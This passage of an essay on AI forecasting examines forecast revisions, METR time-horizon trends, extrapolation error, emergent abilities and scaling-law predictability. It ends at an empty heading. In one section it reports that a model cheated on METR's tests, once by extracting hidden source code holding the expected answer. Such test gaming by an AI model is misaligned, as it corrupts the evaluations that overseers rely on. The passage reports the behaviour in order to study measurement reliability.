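| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's researchers | an even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's researchers | probably 2027 |

In November, Kokotajlo expected AI to replace every researcher sooner than he had, in April, expected it to automate coding, even though replacing every researcher is harder. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the makers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Benchmark scores were rising when the dates moved later. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, moving Lifland's median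 from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed by August and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

The change in November was much bigger, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if METR is right, the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in the earlier grading it had been behind. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. Zvi himself still thinks it slightly more likely than not that 2027 will pass without the arrival of an AI able to replace all the researchers.

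Forecasters ought to respond to evidence, so changing a forecast is not a mistake in itself. But if one report can move Lifland's median by about three years, anyone who relies on such a median should allow for an error of at least that size. The new dates could also move back if METR's estimate turns out to be too high.

### Surveys about distant dates

No one can yet score the longest-range forecasts, but we can check whether they are consistent. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time businesses need to adopt the technology, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take once machines can do every task better. Sarma and colleagues also say that rewording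 a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

The forecast dates also changed a lot in a short time. In the previous year's survey, the median date for AI outperforming humans at every task was 2060, and the median for full automation was 2164. A year later, the first date was 13 years earlier and the second was 48 years earlier. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI has shrunk from about fifty years to about five. If the earlier estimates had properly accounted for how fast AI might improve, later revisions would have been equally likely to go in either direction. Several large revisions in the same direction suggest that the early estimates were too late, although they could all reflect the same surprise, the success of language models.

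The panel that underestimated the 2026 time horizon gives an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's short-term error is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but we can't infer from it by how much. A forecaster could underestimate test scores and still be right that AI will take decades to meet this standard in the last few occupations.

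Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* specifies what "powerful AI" should mean and gives the prediction around a 6% chance of coming true.

### Which way the errors lean

Most of the large errors in benchmark forecasts have underestimated progress, while forecasts of wider change have more often overestimated it. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in the AI Progress Tournament on Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A forum copy of the analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, adds that the errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so the total showed no bias. The analyst also doubted the relevance of some non-benchmark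 questions, such as one about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which do little work on AI.

The boldest public predictions have also tended to be too early. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. It also records a prediction, made with 60% confidence, that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did. Mother Jones reports that late in 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. If the proof holds up, the prediction was wrong about the company and the year, but much closer than a forecast of 2050 would have been.

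Revenue does not fit the pattern. The AI Digest respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet they underestimated revenue by half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Two forecasts of practical ability, also a "real-world" measure, were too high. Naam reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete in real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

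One possible reason for the pattern is that developers work to improve the scores they publish. This can't explain everything, because AI Digest respondents made the same argument about SWE-bench Verified and their forecasts for that benchmark were too optimistic. The choice of questions may also matter. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to date scientific advances that occurred after the models' training data ended. All six gave dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. But every advance in the test had happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster would have allowed for some advances taking decades or never happening, and so would tend to give late dates for those that did happen. A collection of famous AI milestones has the same bias because it leaves out the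 milestones that AI has not reached.

Tournaments that fix their questions in advance largely avoid this problem, but their benchmark forecasts were still mostly too slow. A cautious person should therefore move a forecast of a testable ability somewhat earlier before using it to rule anything out. As a rough guide to how much earlier, the MATH forecast looked four years ahead and was three years too late. With the same error, a capability that forecasters expect in 2032 could arrive in 2029, so it would be unsafe to rule out its effects before 2031. Not every forecast is that far off, but an error of that size would be enough to make the exclusion wrong.

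### Accuracy and views on catastrophe

The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and were also less worried about AI. Their underestimates of progress may not mean that they also underestimated the danger, because the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

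This is weak evidence that forecasting skill and worry about AI are unrelated. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Suppose the true correlation between them was 0.3, but luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in people's scores on these 38 questions. The expected correlation between score and worry would then be $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.15, which the institute could easily have missed. The questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and being right about those may have little to do with being right about AI.

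More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he has, the evidence will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Several more years without AGI would therefore do very little to show that the less worried superforecasters had been right.

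## How far ahead a fitted trend can be trusted

In the 2022 tournament, a typical forecaster could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. But a rule that works for next year may fail badly over ten years. Before using a trend to rule out a capability before some date, a forecaster needs to know how wrong the trend could be by then.

### Why errors grow with distance

Older technologies have much longer records than AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for products such as transistors, solar panels and polystyrene. They treated each cost as a *random walk with drift*, in which the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost resumes its usual decline from a higher level, with no tendency to return to the old trend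 line.

Suppose the shocks have variance *K*², and a forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes in cost predicts the cost τ years ahead. The forecast error has two sources.

1. New shocks accumulate. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute $\tau K^2$.
2. The forecaster estimated the drift by averaging *m* noisy changes, and that average has variance $K^2/m$. The mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and contributes $\tau^2 K^2/m$.

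The variance of the forecast error is therefore

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With six yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 25/6, or about 9.2. The variance of the forecast error is therefore about 9.2 times that of one year's shock, and its standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is about three times that of one year's shock. In practice the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same six changes. Relative to that estimate, the expected squared error grows by a further factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), here 5/3, so the typical error is almost four times the estimated *K*.

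The second source becomes larger than the first once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back. METR's time horizons start with a model from 2019, so this happens about seven years ahead for the full trend and about two years ahead for a trend that starts in 2024.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data from 53 technologies. They used six years of data at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared some 6,400 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to be followed by others in the same direction, and when Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched well. Some of these histories contain breaks in the trend, so the measured errors include their effect. However, the test covered only technologies whose costs had clearly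 fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

Even a long, steady trend leaves considerable doubt about its future. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year for more than three decades, yet Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Anyone who needed 99% confidence could not have used their forecast to rule out seventeen years without progress.

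Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. In a typical year, progress departs from the trend by roughly three quarters of the average yearly improvement. This relation may not hold for METR's time horizons, which measure task length rather than cost and have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies they studied. If it does hold, and the horizon doubles every seven months, a one-year forecast would typically be too high or too low by a factor of 2.7, and a five-year forecast by a factor of about 16.

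*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend the trend in cost over time with forecasts from Wright's law, which relates cost to the total amount ever produced. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so getting the same date from both is not independent confirmation.

### Choosing the curve

The formula assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests that choice on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line, the slowest-growing, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve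 to the early data, checked its predictions against later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They scored the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. A single line fitted WeirdML best, but its data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

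Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best one, so the researchers could not pin down the growth rate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rule something out. Curves that nearly match over six months can be far apart a few years later. Suppose an index is now rising at 15 points a year. Over six months, a straight line adds 7.5 points, while a hyperbola that has the same slope today and reaches infinity in four years adds 8.6. One unusually good or bad model could hide a difference that small. After three years, the line has added 45 points and the hyperbola 180.

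Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task that human experts can do, with at least a 50% success rate, would have an infinite 50% time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. An exponential could therefore fit every measurement until shortly before AGI and still give the wrong date for it. METR defends using an exponential by pointing out that it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That was a good reason to use an exponential for the next forecast, but it gives only weak support for a forecast ten years ahead.

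### METR's first trend, one year later

Enough time has passed to check the original trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. METR (2026) remeasured Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, on a revised set of tasks and found a horizon of 60 minutes. The table extends the 212-day trend from that model and compares it with METR's results for three later models.

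| Model | Released | Horizon on the old trend | Measured horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 103 minutes | 214 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 minutes | 320 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 186 minutes | 719 minutes | 3.9 |

On the old trend, the horizon would not have reached 719 minutes until March 2027, more than a year later than it did. Even the fastest doubling time in the confidence interval gives only 244 minutes for February 2026.

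This check starts from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon could have been anywhere from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 would raise the last prediction to 328 minutes, still less than half the measured value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also above the trend line when it came out, so starting from the line would make the miss larger. The measurement for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain too, and the lower end of its interval, a little over five hours, is close to 328 minutes. But Kwa and colleagues explain that errors in different models' horizons tend to go the same way, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts them all. The first horizon is therefore unlikely to have been far too low while the last was far too high.

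METR also made a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The 719 minutes includes this correction, but the first two measured values in the table predate it. When METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of analysing Opus 4.6, the combination of changes that lowered its horizon most gave 309 minutes, which is still two thirds higher than the old trend implied.

The miss was not extraordinary by the standard of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, since a factor of 3.9 is only moderately larger than the typical one-year error of 2.7. The confidence interval was too narrow because it covered uncertainty about the past growth rate but not the possibility that the rate would change. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a possible change. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, which would have predicted 602 minutes for February 2026, close to the result. The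 researchers had much less confidence in this recent trend because it was based on very few models. Their caution was reasonable, but the longer record they used instead predicted the next year much worse.

The same choice affected their longer forecast. They calculated that, if the trend continued, there was an 80% chance that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A projection that starts again from Opus 4.6 reaches that horizon in April 2028, before the interval begins, even with the 212-day doubling time. With the 89-day doubling time that METR later found for models since 2024, the date is January 2027. Kwa and colleagues had said that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the growth rate and differences between their tasks and real work, which the interval left out.

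### Changes in the measuring instrument

Part of any apparent change of pace may come from the test. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The measured horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

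An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does little harm to a long forecast, and the same is true of a constant gap between test results and practical use. Errors that affect the newest models more than the old ones are worse, because they change the slope of the trend.

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was of this kind. The program that fits each model's success curve had been penalising steep curves, so the fitted curves were too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. The fitted growth rate has changed little. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file on his website, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

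METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 shows how fragile results become near the top of the scale. The corrected value was 11 hours 59 minutes. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public tasks in machine learning research. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained the model on any of those tasks. A rough allowance for errors in the estimated task lengths cut the original value to 7 hours 38 minutes.

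In another experiment, METR edited the record so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on these short tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks. Better data on very long tasks would have constrained the curve more.

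METR's enlarged test set had few long tasks. None took more than 30 hours, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 took 16 hours or more. METR's progress report for February 2026 already described the set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then scored "at least 16 hours". Ruling something out requires an upper limit on what a system can do, and this score gives only a lower limit. The much longer tasks in METR's November update should help, though forecasters will have to connect yet another version of the test to the earlier ones.

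In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

- 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40, if cheating counts as failure
- 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating
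- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considered none of these figures robust. The first and last are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about eighteen months of progress at four months per doubling. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and would not allow full automation of AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. This is sensible when a measurement is uncertain, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it isn't new evidence that the trend has continued.

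METR has been open about these problems. In a January note (METR 2026), one of the original study's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of time horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

### One main source

Other measurements could compensate for these weaknesses if enough of them existed. Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. He found estimates of training computation for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish how much computation they used for training, and METR had measured none of the 35 *open-weight* systems in the sample, whose trained models anyone can download.

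Some people expect progress to slow when developers can no longer afford such large increases in computing power. To predict when that will happen, they need to know how much the horizon grows as computation grows. They can't learn this from seven systems that come from a short period and also differ in their data and training methods.

Costa also examined how the two versions of METR's test relate. On the seven systems he could compare, a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, though the true figure could plausibly be close to 2 or as high as 2.6. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems. Anyone who joins old and new results into one trend line without adjusting for the change of test may mistake that change for faster progress.

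Costa's audit contains 71 quantitative results, not counting model releases, and 52 of them came from METR. Those 52 share tasks, scoring and methods of analysis, so a flaw in any of these could affect them all, and they should not be counted as independent confirmations. Costa selected his systems and does not claim that they represent the whole field. He acknowledges that developers may hold much better data privately. Such data would help a company forecast its own progress, but outsiders could not use it to check a claim that something has been ruled out.

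Costa asks forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier versions, and how far their sources depend on one another. He also asks them to choose a scoring method in advance and test their forecasts on later data.

### How long an exclusion can last

Farmer and Lafond's formula can give a rough answer if we assume that AI is as unpredictable for its speed as their technologies were. The typical yearly shock is then about 0.77 of a year's progress. Suppose the trend puts a capability *T* years away. For the chance of its arrival within τ years to be below 1%, the remaining distance has to exceed 2.33 standard deviations:

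$$T - \tau > 2.33 \times 0.77 \times \sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

An AI that could complete, half the time, a project that would occupy one person for ten working years (20,000 hours) would be about 10.7 doublings beyond Opus 4.6. The table uses METR's three doubling times, starts from February 2026, and sets *m* to the number of years each trend covers.

| Trend | Doubling time | Ten-year projects arrive after | Longest exclusion at the 1% level |
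|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.8 years | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.6 years | 9 months |

These figures are generous. If shocks tend to follow one another in the same direction, the longest exclusion shrinks to a little over two years. The formula also assumes that the chosen trend is right and that the measured horizon of the best public model is close to that of the best model anywhere. It does not allow for a jump larger than any in the histories of the 53 technologies.

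The three rows use largely the same measurements and differ mainly in where the trend begins, yet the longest exclusion lasts more than three times as long as the shortest. Over the year to February 2026, the recent trend predicted much better than the long one, so a cautious person would use the last row, or at most the middle one. On that basis, fitted trends can rule out an ability more than a thousandfold beyond today's systems for about a year, but they can't rule out one only a few doublings away for even that long.

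Ruling out a dangerous ability for five years is much harder. Even on the slowest trend, the ability would have to be about ten years away, which corresponds to a project that would take more than 3,000 working years. Few of the dangerous abilities people worry about are plausibly that far off.

A shorter exclusion can be renewed when new measurements arrive. The nine-month exclusion, counted from Opus 4.6, ran out in November 2026. Renewing it required an upper limit on what the best systems could do at that time, but from May until the November update, METR's published test could give only a lower limit for the strongest model on its chart.

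## Whether capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps

A trend fitted to past data allows for ordinary ups and downs, but not for a jump larger than any in that data. How much a forecaster should allow for such jumps depends on how often they happen and whether there are warning signs. In AI, much of the evidence comes from researchers who trained similar models at several sizes and compared the results. They found that a model's average error in predicting text falls very regularly as the model grows, but they disagree about whether useful abilities improve as regularly.

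### Predicting GPT-4

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is its average error at this task, and gets smaller as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a scaling law for the loss:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of smaller models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant *c* is the error that no amount of computation removes. If *b* were −0.05, for example, ten thousand times as much computation would cut the first term by 37%.

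OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the result to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It reports that the prediction was highly accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI kept the model's size and training computation secret.

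A low loss is not a useful ability, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for the exercises in the HumanEval benchmark. This time it based its predictions on smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest exercises, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

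The formula for these predictions uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero. OpenAI therefore included only exercises that every smaller model had solved at least once in many attempts. The method can predict how a weak ability will grow, but it can't predict when models will gain an ability that the smaller ones lack completely, which is often what ruling out a catastrophe requires.

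Even the regular trend in a model's loss takes care to estimate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They could not estimate a reliable law from only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one from 256. They still warn that small errors compound when extrapolating the loss to much larger models.

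### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes tasks on which progress did not appear to follow the smooth curve of a scaling law. It defines an *emergent ability* as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores on these tasks stay close to random guessing as models grow, then rise steeply.

One example is a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then did much better at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came only at 68 billion, so knowing one family's threshold would not have revealed the other's.

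A second example is the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the design or training method might be to blame, and recommended trying a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later passed the test just because it was larger. Anyone who had concluded from GPT-3's failure that models of this kind could not do the task would have ruled out an ability that appeared in the next generation.

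### All the steps right

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They examined the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. One gives a point only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option.

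If an answer has *L* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$. The table shows how this probability changes as *p* rises.

| Accuracy on each step | All 10 steps right | All 32 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
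| 99% | 90% | 72% |

On a task with ten steps, raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of getting every step right from about 35% to 90%. A model with 50% accuracy per step would probably score zero on a test of a hundred such questions, and would appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. The sudden rise became gradual when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. In another test, they still marked whole answers right or wrong but asked many more questions, and found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance.

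This explains the jump but does not make it harmless, because many real tasks give no partial credit either. A program with one wrong line may not run, for example. The UK AI Security Institute has a test of this kind, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. By the table's arithmetic, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of a complete attack from 3% to 72%. The average number of steps completed before the first failure would rise only from about 9 to 27. Defenders would care mainly about the chance of a complete attack, but the average number of steps would give forecasters earlier warning.

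Gradual improvement gives warning only if somebody has worked out which steps a dangerous task needs and measured them separately. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, therefore went too far in suggesting that the finding could perhaps put to rest the worry about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true. If a model with 90% accuracy learned to notice and repair half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would be 95%, and its success on ten-step tasks would rise from 35% to 60%. A forecaster who tracked only its error rate before corrections would miss this improvement.

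### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rule explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what size the scores would rise, and some of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require a long chain of correct steps. They therefore called the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best.

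Schaeffer and colleagues replied that, on multiple-choice questions, LaMDA's sudden gains disappeared when they used the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives each option. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, both the Brier score and the probability the model gave the correct answer stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain point, then began to improve. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different measure.

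Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. Their results fell into two groups instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure of error. Suppose the share of successful runs rises from 10% at one model size to 30% at the next. The average improves gradually, but a company that trains only one large model gets either a success or a failure, and it may not be able to predict which from its previous model.

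The best evidence for predictability comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). When only five models cover a huge range of sizes, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. The paper used many more models and found smooth S-shaped curves on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Results from models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where the steep part of the curve would begin.

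Much of the disagreement comes from treating "sudden" and "unpredictable" as the same thing. Water freezes suddenly as it cools, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. The results on those four tasks suggest that researchers can sometimes predict sudden gains in ability too. To rule out an ability, though, a forecaster has to know that this particular ability is one of the predictable ones.

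### How often scaling predicts a score

A model's loss may predict its scores on fewer than half of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, varied too much to show a clear pattern, had no trend, or suddenly improved.

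Most of these irregularities are not jumps, but they can still mislead a forecaster. For example, a forecaster may be reassured by a falling score that later rises. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

Small changes in the experiment can also alter the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 39% figure is therefore not a fixed property of language models. Lourie and colleagues say their result describes current practice and that better techniques might make scaling more predictable.

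Two studies from 2026 support that hope. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict how a language model's scores will develop over the rest of its training, using the scores from the first fifth of the run and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula, even though the formula was given the true future loss.

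The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since the range that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%. But it can only make forecasts once a training run is under way, and the largest model in the test had 12 billion parameters. The standard formula's error was about four times as large on models with a different design, size and training data as on models like those it had been fitted to. This supports the worry that a new method could make old trends useless.

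van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, worked on the harder problem of small models that score zero. Their method is to make the test easier by giving the model part of the solution. They may show the first few lines, hide some of the words, or let a stronger model influence the answer. In its simplest form, their formula for the expected score is

$$\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

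where σ is the S-shaped function from the capability index, *C* is now the logarithm of computation or model size, and *H* is the amount of help. The β's are constants. More help has the same effect as a larger model, so researchers can learn the shape of the curve from small models with hints and then set *H* to zero to predict a large model without them.

Researchers tested whether hints could help predict models' scores on grade-school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models in one family scored close to zero until their training computation reached 10²² operations. Using hints with models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within three percentage points of its actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks they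 tested, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that this method could, among other uses, give early warning of an ability when every score so far is zero. However, the simpler versions need a written solution, which testers could produce for a known kind of cyberattack but not for a plan that nobody has thought of. Ruling out a catastrophe also depends on correctly predicting that an ability will not appear. The main comparison gives little evidence about whether the method would do this, because it leaves out cases in which even the largest model scored zero without hints.

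### Fast rises on single benchmarks

Some recent benchmark scores have risen far faster than overall measures of AI capability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score among the leading AI models was about 0.5%. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months later.

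That figure comes from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and is the fair one to compare with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working memory. Changing the harness alone added 37 percentage points. A forecaster who relies on a low score has to ask whether a different harness could raise it.

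Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that mathematics benchmark, have a similar history. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, on the original 50 problems, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Part of the rise may come from the corrections, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong.

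Over roughly the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. That is close to its pace since 2024, when models that reason at length became common. A single benchmark score can jump while the index rises steadily, because the same gain in capability raises a score near 50% much more than one near zero on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fit to each benchmark. On the original ARC-AGI benchmark, going from 5% to 95% takes about 29 index points, or about two years at 15 points a year.

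Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose too fast to fit that curve. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%, came out about seven months before Astra. At 15 points a year, the index rises about nine points in that time. A benchmark's curve would have to be about three times as steep as the original ARC-AGI's for scores to rise from 0.5% to 62.7% over nine index points.

The puzzles may be similar in difficulty, so that a model able to solve one can soon solve most of them. Or developers may have improved this particular skill faster than others. In the second case the index would barely change, because ARC-AGI-3 would be only one of dozens of benchmarks in it. A rapid improvement in a dangerous skill would also barely change the index.

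The index can also make new benchmarks look harder than they are. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the available scores come from the flat part of the curve near zero. A forecaster who used those estimates would predict high scores later than they arrive.

A lasting change in the general pace of progress would be easier to detect, though detecting it would take time. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace after two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

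### Jumps in older technologies

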